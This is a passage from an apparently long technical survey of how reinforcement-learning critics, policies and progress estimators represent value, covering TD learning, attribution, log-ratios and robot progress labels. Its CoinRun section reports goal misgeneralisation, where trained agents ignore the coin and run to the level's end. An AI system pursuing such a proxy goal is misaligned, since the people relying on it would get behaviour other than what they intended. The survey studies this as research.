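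So if a probe reads value more easily from one actor than from another, the first may have visited more revealing states. A fair comparison would run both networks on the same observations. The percentages are also rough, because the estimator sometimes underestimates the information in an image. Mutual information also includes information in forms that a linear probe can't use.

Level identity is a nuisance variable for anyone reading value, and the critic is full of it. The PPO critic kept about 88% of the available information about the level, against 52% for the separate actor. Garcin and colleagues also prove a bound that ties this information in the actor to its average loss of return on new levels:

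$$\text{loss on new levels} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z_A;L)}$$

Here |L| is the number of training levels and D is twice the largest possible size of a value. If values lie between 0 and 1, D is 2. With 200 levels and one nat of level information (about 1.4 bits), the loss can be at most 0.2, and it may be much smaller.

In the experiments, PPO with separate trunks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. But value information can still help an actor. The phasic policy gradient algorithm trains the actor's trunk to predict value, and it works well. Garcin and colleagues found that this training helped when each batch of data was large and varied, and they suggest that the actor benefits from information that holds across levels. All of their agents learned from their own current behaviour in games and simulated control tasks, so the findings may not apply to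 robot policies that imitate demonstrations.

### What temporal-difference learning does to a critic

The training method also leaves its mark. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the order in which TD learning corrects different kinds of error. They start with a table of values and split the critic's error into patterns across states. Each pattern has a number λ, which is the factor by which it changes when every state's error is replaced by the average error one step later. An error that is the same everywhere has λ = 1. An error that flips sign at every step has λ = −1. After training for a time t, the size eᵢ of pattern i is

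$$e_i(t) = e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda_i)\,t}\; e_i(0)$$

With γ = 0.99, the exponent is −0.01t for the constant error and −1.99t for the flipping one. At t = 2, about 98% of the constant error remains, but only 2% of the flipping error. Monte Carlo learning shrinks every error pattern at the same rate and would leave 14% of each. TD learning thus fits abrupt differences between neighbouring states early and the overall level late. This is the training-time counterpart of Fujimoto and colleagues' result that a constant offset barely shows in the TD error.

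Neural networks generalise best from smooth targets, and early TD targets are not smooth. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network trained on them learns to treat each state separately. To test this, they updated a network on a single transition and recorded how its value predictions changed for every state in a set. Repeating this for each transition gives a matrix. The matrix has full rank if the network behaves like a table, with each update changing only one state's prediction, and rank 1 if all the predictions move together.

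In DQN agents trained on Atari games with frequent rewards, the update matrices came to resemble those of a lookup table, and updating one state's value changed other states' values less than it had before training. Without rewards, the matrices' rank stayed low. C51 gave similar results, so predicting a distribution of returns doesn't prevent this loss of generalization between states. In Procgen, a separate critic's matrix had a higher rank than the actors' matrices, at least early in training.

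Lyle and colleagues then trained fresh networks to copy the finished PPO policies. The copies matched or outperformed the originals on new levels, with clear gains in games such as *BigFish* and *Climber*. This fits the explanation, since the fresh networks never trained on the jumpy early targets. However, their targets also stayed fixed throughout training, which could have helped by itself.

The 2025 results from Garcin and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for a critic's poor generalisation. If accurate values depend on the level, a critic needs level-specific features however it learns, and some of its poor generalisation comes from predicting values accurately. Training one critic on full returns and another on TD targets, with the same data, would help to separate this effect from that of TD learning.

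Errors can also spread too far. Suppose a wall divides two rooms and only one contains a reward. Points on either side of the wall have nearly identical coordinates but very different values, and a smooth network blurs the boundary. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) trained critics on 100 random walks in maps like this. With Monte Carlo learning, the errors stayed close to the wall, but with TD learning the critic overestimated values well into the empty room, because each inflated estimate became part of the target for its neighbours. Penedones and colleagues call this *leakage propagation*.

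They also solve a simple case exactly. States 0, 1, 2 and so on lead away from the wall, and all have a true value of zero. The network is stuck with an error of α at state 0. From any other state, the agent moves one step away from the wall with probability p, which is below one half, or one step back with probability q = 1 − p. TD learning then settles on

$$V(s) = \alpha\,\rho^{\,s}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-4pq\gamma^2}}{2p\gamma}$$

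When p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, ρ is 0.73 and the critic's error ten steps from the wall is about 5% of α. Raising γ to 0.99 raises ρ to 0.96 and that error to 64% of α. As γ approaches 1, the error spreads across the whole room. The best forecast in this example would be zero everywhere beyond state 0, but TD learning doesn't find it.

A camera-based robot could face the same problem without any walls. A cup in a firm grip and a cup about to slip may look almost the same but differ greatly in value. Penedones and colleagues note that a sudden change in value over time is harmless if the observations before and after look very different, so a cup lying on the floor should cause less trouble than a cup held slightly wrong.

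Agents that choose actions by their estimated value have a further problem. Their learning target contains the highest estimate in the next state:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose three actions each have a true value of 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the three averages 0.575, because it is 0.6 unless all three are low, which has a probability of 1/8. With ten actions, the largest estimate averages almost 0.6. Bootstrapping then passes the overestimate back to earlier states.

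This is *overestimation bias*. Double DQN, another of the successors in Bista's textbook, reduces it by choosing the action with the current network and estimating that action's value with an older copy. If the two networks' errors were independent, the average in the example would return to 0.5. In practice the errors are related, so some bias can remain. The critic in PPO avoids this bias because it estimates the value of the policy's own behaviour, and its target doesn't take a maximum over actions.

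### What CoinRun critics respond to

Hilton and colleagues wanted to know which objects on the screen raised or lowered their critic's output. They worked from the third convolutional layer, whose activations a, taken together, matched recognisable objects. Their method, *integrated gradients*, scales all the activations in the layer from zero up to their actual values and adds up each one's effect on V along the way:

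$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial V(\beta a)}{\partial a_i}\, d\beta$$

The attributions sum to the difference between the actual value and the value with the whole layer at zero. For example, if V = 0.6 + 0.3 × coin − 0.2 × saw and both features equal 1, the attributions are +0.3 for the coin and −0.2 for the saw. They sum to 0.1, the difference between the actual value of 0.7 and the value of 0.6 with both features at zero.

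Coins mostly had positive attributions, and saws and enemies negative ones. The method also explained some of the critic's errors. In one frame the value rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. In another it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network misidentified the crouching player as a saw. Each error lasted a single time step and didn't affect the player's behaviour, but the second could have triggered an alarm designed to detect sudden drops in value.

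To check that the features mattered, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received the saw feature. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. Making the saws invisible in the images raised saw failures to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. The edit shows that the saw feature affects the player's actions, but not that the value estimate does, because the feature is in the shared trunk and feeds both the policy and value heads.

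When Hilton and colleagues trained networks on only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, and the features behind it focused on irrelevant background objects. They suspect the network had memorised how many steps were left. On those 100 levels, the value estimate would look like an excellent measure of progress. But these networks finished new levels only 62% to 64% of the time, compared with more than 99% for networks trained on 100,000 levels.

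Attribution is difficult when objects always appear together. In CoinRun, the coin appears with a long wall at the end of the level. If the end of the level should add 2 points to the value, the network can assign 1 point to the coin and 1 to the wall, or 3 to the coin and −1 to the wall, and its output hardly changes.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on the Procgen version of CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

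The critic's average output, measured over 950 images from different stages of levels with and without a visible coin, was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had learned to predict reward from the player's surroundings at the end of the level, which was perfectly accurate in training. In the new levels, its output would keep rising as the player ran past the coin toward an empty corner.

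Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's output peaked when the player was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been, and fell once the player was through. The actor still went through all 114 times it reached the wall. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and neither had learned to go for the coin.

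A trained actor never consults its critic, though the paper treats the mismatch between them as a failure of the actor to follow the critic. During training, moving right had nearly always led to reward and the run ended at the coin, so the actor had never encountered a reason to stop. The space beyond the wall was also new to the critic, so its output there may mean little. The result still matters for anyone who hopes to infer a policy's goal from its critic, because the two can agree throughout training and then disagree as soon as the scene changes.

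Varied training reduces goal misgeneralisation. It fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere at test time.

More recent work examines which levels make it possible to distinguish two goals from an agent's behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a maze in which each chest needs a key and only chests earn a reward. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that also values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that wants only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours to collect keys. Langosco and colleagues had seen agents make this mistake after training on levels where chests outnumbered keys. In those levels, a new key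 does raise the value of the state, because there is still a chest for it to open. A critic could therefore learn that every key is valuable, make accurate predictions throughout training, and then count a fourth key as progress in a maze with three chests.

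## What a policy can know about value when it has no value function

A policy without a critic can still act well. Whether it must compute value internally to do so depends on the decisions it has to make.

Suppose an agent in a corridor of five cells moves one cell left or right at each step. A wall closes the left end, and stepping out of the right end earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, the values of the cells under the best policy are, from left to right, 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, but the best action in every cell is to move right. A program that ignores its input and always outputs "right" is therefore a perfect policy, even though nothing inside it distinguishes the first cell from the last.

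A real network that sees a picture of the corridor might still carry its position through several layers, just as the actors that Garcin and colleagues trained kept plenty of value information. A policy may therefore contain value information, but the corridor example shows that good behaviour alone isn't enough to infer it.

### What action probabilities reveal

Many policies choose actions through a softmax over raw scores, called *logits*. Suppose the scores are action values divided by a *temperature* τ, where a lower temperature makes the policy favour the best action more strongly:

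$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

Adding a constant c to every action value in a state multiplies the numerator and denominator of each action's softmax probability by the same factor, e^{c/τ}, so the probabilities stay the same. For example, a robot's two actions might be worth 0.9 and 0.7 when it has a firm grip on a cup, and 0.3 and 0.1 when its grip is slipping. With τ = 0.1, the robot takes the first action 88% of the time in both situations, so its behaviour doesn't reveal that the second is much worse.

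Taking logarithms shows what the probabilities do contain:

$$\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V_{\text{soft}}(s),\qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s)=\tau\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}$$

The *soft value* is value plus a bonus for keeping actions varied. It is 0.91 for the firm grip and 0.31 for the slipping one, but the difference on the left is −0.013 for the first action in both cases. A softmax policy therefore determines a kind of advantage but not the value itself.

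Value can sometimes be inferred from advantages. In the corridor, going left wastes two steps, which reduces the return by 19% of the cell's value. A softmax policy with τ = 0.1 would move right with probability 0.80 in the second cell and 0.87 in the last, so an observer who knew the layout could infer the distance to the reward. This works only because of discounting. With γ = 1, both actions are worth 1 in every cell, so the policy would choose them with equal probability.

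*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses the softmax relation as a reason to look for value inside language models, but calls it motivation, not proof.

The logits contain one number that the probabilities don't, the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials. If the logits were action values divided by τ, this number multiplied by τ would be the soft value. But ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, so it leaves this number undetermined. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses that freedom to train the same network to produce a second score, called an energy.

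*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) measured energy, which is minus the logarithm of that sum, in a frozen 3-billion-parameter language model playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On the tokens that stated the model's moves, average energy had a correlation of 0.54 with how much the reward varied within a group of runs. On the reasoning tokens, the correlation was indistinguishable from noise. Variance differs from value because, with a success-or-failure reward and a chance of success p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is the same for a 20% chance as for an 80% chance.

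A developer can also fix the free number by choosing a different training method. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares two ways to train a language model to find paths through a network of points. Policy-gradient training adjusts the probabilities of whole paths, while Q-learning trains the logits to approximate action values. The largest logit is therefore a value estimate after successful Q-learning, but policy-gradient training does not guarantee this.

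### When a log-ratio is a TD error

One common way of training language models comes closer to revealing value. It uses reinforcement learning but penalises the model for drifting away from a *reference policy* π_ref, usually the same model before this stage. For each token, the penalty reduces the model's reward by β log(π/π_ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the form of the best possible policy under this penalty.

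In their setting, the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. Adding the token gives the next state s′ with certainty. There is no discount, and the value after the final token is zero. The best policy π* is then a softmax with β as its temperature:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}$$

The action value Q* is the reward for this token, plus the part of the penalty that depends on the reference policy, plus the soft value of the next state:

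$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)+V^*(s')$$

Take the logarithm of the first equation, multiply by β, and replace Q* with the second:

$$\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

Moving the reference term to the left gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side is a TD error with γ = 1, using the task reward and the values of the penalised problem. Anyone with access to both models can compute the left-hand side from their output probabilities, without a critic or a probe.

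Suppose the reference model picks the right first step of a solution half the time, the right step leads to a reward of 1 and the wrong one to 0, and β = 1. The soft value at the start is then log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.62. The best penalised policy picks the right step with probability 0.73, so the log-ratio for that step is log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38. This equals the reward minus the soft value, 1 − 0.62. The log-ratio for the wrong step is likewise 0 − 0.62 = −0.62.

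The log-ratios still don't give the level of value. Like other undiscounted TD errors, they add up to the change in value since the start, as long as no reward has arrived. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 on an easy question therefore looks the same as a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 on a hard one. The starting value can be found by subtraction once the response is complete and scored, but that is too late to warn of a failure during the response.

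Running totals of the log-ratios also drift. In the example, the policy's two log-ratios average 0.11 when weighted by its own probabilities, whereas an ordinary TD error averages zero when the values are right. The average is positive because V* subtracts the penalties still to come, so it tends to rise as the model incurs them. On text written by the reference model, the total drifts downward, since Rafailov and colleagues show that the average log-ratio there is negative whenever the two models differ. An alarm calibrated on one model's text could therefore misfire on another's.

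### Where real models depart from the ideal

The derivation assumes that training found the best policy for one known reward. No real training run does this exactly, and the error is hard to detect from the model alone. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is the ideal policy for *some* reward, so even a badly trained model satisfies the equation if we choose the reward to fit. The log-ratio is informative only if we fix the reward in advance and compare the resulting values with what actually happens.

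Even with an ideal policy, several reward functions fit the same log-ratios, because adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, for any function Φ of the state, doesn't change the best policy. A high log-ratio could therefore mean that a token earned immediate reward or that it raised the expected future reward. If the only reward comes at the end, it means the token raised the expected future reward.

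Assuming determinism is a more serious problem for agents that act in the world. When an action can have several results, V*(s′) in the equation becomes an average over those results, and the log-ratio equals the expected TD error of the action. If a robot closes its gripper on a wet cup and the cup slips, the log-ratio reflects how good it was to close the gripper, but not the slip, because the policy didn't choose it. A language-model agent has the same gap when a web page fails to load or a test returns an error, which is often when an engineer would most like a warning.

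Rafailov and colleagues applied their result to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt until the log-ratios add up to more for the response that people preferred. The unknown starting value V*(s₀) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Nobody labels individual tokens, and whether the log-ratio at each token means anything is an open question.

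Rafailov and colleagues support this mainly with examples. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, to summarise Reddit posts. For a post about a $38,000 job offer, they changed the summary to mention $250,000 and a management position. The log-ratios changed at those words and stayed similar for most others. A TD error should behave this way, but so would a detector of factual mistakes that doesn't forecast the outcome. Rafailov and colleagues describe the result as qualitative and call for larger studies.

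They also tested whether *beam search*, which extends several continuations at once and keeps the most probable, improves the summaries. In theory it should, because an ideal policy gives the highest probability to the continuation with the best combination of reward, penalty and future value. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model beat the preferred human summary 10 to 15 percentage points more often with five beams than with one. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and worse. The gain fits the theory but doesn't show that the probabilities contained value, because beam search can also help models that never received a reward.

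The title of a later paper, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), presupposes that such readouts have a weakness. To find out whether log-ratios can score individual reasoning steps, researchers need to compare them with success rates measured from each step.

### Decisions that depend on value

Value becomes useful to a policy when the policy can do something other than continue. For example, the robot with the cup could have a third action, which is to put everything back and start again. A fresh attempt succeeds 70% of the time, and the lost time subtracts 0.1, so starting again is worth 0.6 in every state. The robot should continue when its grip is firm, because the better of its original two actions is worth 0.9, and start again when the grip is slipping, because the better one is then worth only 0.3. A softmax policy with τ = 0.1 would start again 4% of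 the time with the firm grip and 95% of the time with the slipping one.

The new action has a known value, so it fixes the constant that the softmax argument left open:

$$Q(s,a)=0.6+\tau\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(\text{restart}\mid s)}$$

A policy that always takes the best action only has to represent whether its chances are above or below 0.6. If it had options to stop for several different payoffs, it would need to distinguish its chances more finely.

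Risk-taking can also depend on how a run is going. A robot that must store two cups before a deadline should carry them one at a time if it has time for two trips, and risk carrying both at once if it doesn't. The robot may need only the time remaining to make this choice, so a policy that takes more risks when it is losing isn't necessarily estimating its chance of success.

Two recent papers prove theorems based on this kind of reasoning. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. To choose well, the robot must know which is more likely to work. They prove that if an agent performs well on enough either-or goals of this kind, an outsider can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

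In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) describes such goals as bets. Suppose a grasp holds 70% of the time, and the agent must predict whether more than k of its next ten grasps will hold. The best bet is "more than k" for every k from 0 to 6, and "at most k" from 7 upward. Nayebi's formula counts the seven bets on "more than k", subtracts one half and divides by ten, which gives an estimated success rate of 0.65.

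Longer bets make the estimate more precise. For goals with up to n stages, Richens and colleagues bound the error in a transition probability P by

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where δ is the largest fraction by which the agent falls short of the best achievable success rate. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1. For an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, the choices give no useful bound at all.

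Competence also requires an agent to distinguish two options only when their success rates differ substantially. Nayebi shows that the shortfall δ equals the probability of choosing the worse option times the gap between the two success rates, divided by the better rate. If the options succeed 90% and 30% of the time, an agent with a shortfall of 5% can choose the worse one at most 7.5% of the time. If they succeed 50% and 49% of the time, an agent that always chooses the worse one has a shortfall of only 2%.

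Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state. Nayebi extends the argument to agents that don't, and shows that they need memory. If two histories end in the same camera image but lead to clearly different odds, an agent that bets well on those odds can't treat the histories as the same. This is the closest the theory comes to requiring an internal estimate of success, but it applies only to bets the agent faces, and the corridor agent never faces one.

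Both theorems recover a transition model from the agent's choices across many goals. That model, a goal and a policy are enough to calculate value, but the theorems don't show where the agent stores this information, or that its activations contain a value estimate at each step of a run.

### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

A policy that searches has another use for value, because to compare plans it has to judge where each one leads. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this kind of computation in an agent trained to play Sokoban, where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

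The agent is *model-free*, meaning it has no built-in simulator for trying out moves, but it does have a critic. Bush and colleagues trained it with an actor-critic algorithm, and its policy head and value head take the same final activations as input. Its network has three recurrent layers, which keep a memory between steps, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

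Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of real cases the probe found. Probes given a 3 × 3 patch of second-layer activations scored 0.93 to 0.94 for the four directions of box pushes. Probes given the same patch of the board itself scored 0.40 to 0.42, so the higher scores depended mostly on what the network had computed from the board.

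Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of planned routes. Probes for the agent's exact action several steps ahead did only a little better than probes on the raw board. The agent seems to store where things will go but not to have a linear code for when each move will happen.

To see whether the agent used this map, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. The agent normally chose the short one. At each step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short path. Until the agent or box had taken the long path, they also added the direction for entering it. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long path, and the percentage when they added random directions of similar size instead.

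| Layer | Agent's path | Agent's path, random | Box's path | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Results varied widely between sets of random directions, but the trained probes worked better in every layer. The decoded routes therefore affect what the agent does.

The plan also improves with time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the routes that probes read out became more accurate. In 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved none of these levels when it moved at once, but most of them after waiting. Adding the right part of the plan to its activations let it solve such levels without waiting.

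This is strong evidence of a plan, but Bush and colleagues did not probe for how likely the plan was to succeed. In some levels, the decoded plan began with a route that couldn't work and changed to a longer one that could, which they take as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans. But a network could also drop a route because a wall blocks one square, without scoring the route. The value head does compute a score, but the interventions changed planned routes and did not target that score.

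A decoded plan could still provide a measure of progress. The number of squares from which the agent plans to push a box roughly indicates how much work is left. But if one box is stuck in a corner, the count could keep falling as the agent pushes the other three onto their targets, even though the level can no longer be solved.

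## Learned estimates of progress toward a goal

Researchers use "progress" for several quantities, and the number of box pushes left in a Sokoban agent's plan measures progress in only some of these senses. The quantities mostly match while a run goes smoothly but can differ sharply when something goes wrong.

For example, a robot might take 100 steps to put a cup in a drawer. At step 60, the cup slips out of the gripper and lands on the table. The robot has picked it up again by step 80 and puts it in the drawer at step 100.

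### One run, several scores

The simplest measure is the fraction of time elapsed, t/T, where T is the length of the run. It is 0.59 just before the drop and 0.60 just after it. T is unknown until the run ends, so a network that estimates this fraction during a run has to predict T.

Another measure is the number of steps left until success, T − t. In this run it goes from 41 to 40 as the cup falls. A network can't see the future, however, so the best it can learn is an average over successful runs that pass through a similar state:

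$$d(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,T-t \mid s_t=s,\ \text{success}\,\right]$$

Suppose a robot holding a cup needs 22 more steps on average to finish its task, and retrieving a dropped cup takes 20 extra steps. The average number of steps left then jumps from 22 to 42 when the robot drops the cup. A network trained to predict the steps left can therefore raise its estimate after a setback, even though the label never goes up within a single run.

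When the only reward is 1 for success and γ = 1, the value V(s) is the probability of success, which does not measure how quickly the agent succeeds. This probability might be, for example, 0.9 with the cup in the gripper and 0.6 with the cup on the table.

In 2024 Amrith Setlur and colleagues, who work on language models that solve mathematics problems, proposed to measure the progress made by a single step of a solution. They use the change in the probability of success under a chosen policy μ, called the *prover*:

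$$A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s)$$

This is an advantage, except that μ doesn't have to be the policy that took the step. Adding a step to a written solution has only one possible result, so the formula equals V^μ(s′) − V^μ(s). For the robot, that difference also includes bad luck such as the slip. The score depends heavily on the choice of μ. If μ is the robot's own policy, the drop scores −0.3. If μ is a skilled person operating the robot by remote control, who might succeed 99% of the time before the drop and 97% after it, the drop scores only −0.02. A policy that nearly always fails would also give a score near zero.

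The last quantity is a reward. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described *potential-based shaping*, a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the *potential*, and adds its discounted change to the reward at each step:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The terms cancel over a run just as TD errors do, and what remains is

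$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k F(s_k,s_{k+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential Φ is zero once a run has ended, every run from the same start gets the same total extra reward, −Φ(s₀), so the extra reward can't favour one policy over another. Suppose Φ is 0.2 when the cup is on the table and 0.6 when it is in the gripper, with γ = 1. A robot that picks up the cup, drops it and picks it up again gets +0.4, −0.4 and +0.4, then −0.6 when the run ends, for a total of −0.2. If the designer rewarded only increases in Φ, the robot could earn 0.4 every time it dropped the cup and picked it up again.

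The table gives all these scores for the run. In the last two rows, each number is the change since the previous column.

| Measure | Step 59, cup in gripper | Step 60, cup on table | Step 80, cup in gripper | Step 100, cup in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of time elapsed | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Steps left in this run | 41 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Average steps left from this state | 22 | 42 | 22 | 0 |
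| Probability of success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Change in probability, robot's own policy | | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Shaping reward | | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

The shaping reward is lowest at the moment of success because the potential returns to zero then. Shaping rewards are meant for training and would mislead anyone who read them as a measure of progress. If the potential is the value function, the task reward plus the shaping reward is exactly the TD error.

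### Labels taken from the clock

Most robot data consists of successful demonstrations, and the cheapest label for a video frame is its position in time.

*Generative value learning* (GVL), which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a general-purpose vision-language model a description of a task and the frames of a video in shuffled order, and asks how complete the task is in each frame. The frames are shuffled because the model could otherwise output rising numbers without looking at the images. GVL uses the original order only to check the model's estimates. The method needs the whole video, which limits its use while a robot is still working.

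Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called VLAC to compare two frames. It receives frame i, frame i + Δt and the task description, and outputs how much the second frame advances the task relative to the first. The training label is

$$c_{i,\,i+\Delta t}=\frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

In a video of 100 frames, the pair from frame 20 to frame 60 gets 40/80 = 0.5, because it covers half of the time that was left. In the opposite order the pair gets −40/40 = −1. To turn these comparisons into a running estimate v, which starts at 0, Zhai and colleagues add each one as a share of what remains:

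$$v_{i+\Delta t}=v_i+c_{i,\,i+\Delta t}\,(1-v_i)$$

Each update multiplies the remaining part, 1 − v, by (T − i − Δt)/(T − i). After t frames, the product of these factors simplifies to (T − t)/T, so a VLAC that reproduced its labels perfectly would output v = t/T, the fraction of time elapsed.

That is reasonable if every training video shows steady progress, which Zhai and colleagues assume. Their data includes more than 3,000 hours of human video and about 1,200 hours of public robot data. They soften the assumption by giving a label of zero to pairs of frames whose pixels differ by less than 1% and to pairs deliberately combined with the wrong task description.

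The negative labels come from reversed frames. A successful grasp played backwards shows a gripper neatly placing a cup on the table, which doesn't look much like a cup slipping. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to two other estimators that learn from reversed video, which can be physically implausible and doesn't necessarily show how real mistakes unfold.

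In four real-world tasks, robots that learned with VLAC's output as the reward went from about 30% success to about 90% within 200 attempts, although each success rate comes from only ten trials. VLAC also determined when a task was finished, so the gain can't be attributed to its progress estimates alone.

The reward doesn't fit the shaping formula either. If VLAC followed its labels exactly, a fall in v from 0.6 to 0.2 would give a reward of −0.4/0.4 = −1, and a rise back to 0.6 would give 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. An agent couldn't gain reward by dropping and retrieving a cup, but the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply.

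### Why a clock gets a perfect score

The standard test for these estimators is *value-order correlation* (VOC), which comes from GVL. It is the rank correlation between the predicted progress of a video's frames and their order in time. A score of 1 means the predictions always rise, and 0 means they have no consistent relation to time.

Suppose six frames from the run with the dropped cup have true progress values of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Their ranks are 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and 6, while their positions in time are 1 to 6. With n frames and a difference dᵢ between the two ranks of frame i, the correlation is

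$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 10}{6\times 35}\approx 0.71$$

A perfect estimator scores 0.71 on this run. A program that ignores the images and counts frames scores 1, and would do so even if the robot never picked the cup up again. Wang and colleagues therefore correlate predictions with a target that falls during mistakes. If that target is the six true values, the perfect estimator scores 1 and the frame counter scores 0.71.

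VOC is still informative on videos without mistakes, where progress should rise. On these videos, VLAC's advantage over GVL is clearest on data similar to VLAC's training data. Zhai and colleagues report that VLAC had a VOC of 0.92 on DROID, a robot dataset included in its training, while GVL with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had −0.01. On RT1, which VLAC had not trained on, VLAC scored 0.71 and GVL scored 0.74. Giving VLAC a reference video of the task raised its RT1 score to 0.91.

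VLAC's result on failed runs is harder to interpret. On RoboFAC, a dataset of successful and failed attempts, a score combining the correlations for normal and reversed video averaged 0.89 for successful attempts and 0.44 for failed ones. Zhai and colleagues conclude that VLAC is good at identifying mistakes. The score does drop when VLAC correctly lowers its progress estimate after a mistake, but it also drops when the estimates are noisy, and they may be noisier on failed runs because VLAC trained almost entirely on successful videos. The two averages also don't show how often a failed run would score below a successful one, which is what AUROC measures.

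### π\*0.6: steps left, with a penalty for failure

Training data that includes failures makes it possible to learn a value function that mixes speed with the chance of success. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, did this for a VLA model built by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. A person labels each run as a success or a failure, and the reward at step t is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step of a successful run}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failed run}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

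The constant C_fail is large, so failed runs get low values. Without discounting, the return from any step of a successful run is minus the number of steps left.

A low average return can reflect slow progress or a risk of failure, and the average alone doesn't show which. Suppose C_fail is 500. If success is certain but 200 steps away, the value is −200. If the run will end in 100 steps and has a 20% chance of failure, the value is −100 − 0.2 × 500, which is also −200. The value function in π\*0.6 distinguishes the two cases because it predicts a distribution over 201 possible returns. In the first case, nearly all the probability should be near −200. In the second, 80% should be near −100 and 20% near −600. However, Amin and colleagues use only the average of this distribution when training the policy.

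Each task's values are scaled to lie between −1 and 0 according to the length of its longest run, so a value of −0.4 can represent different numbers of steps in different tasks.

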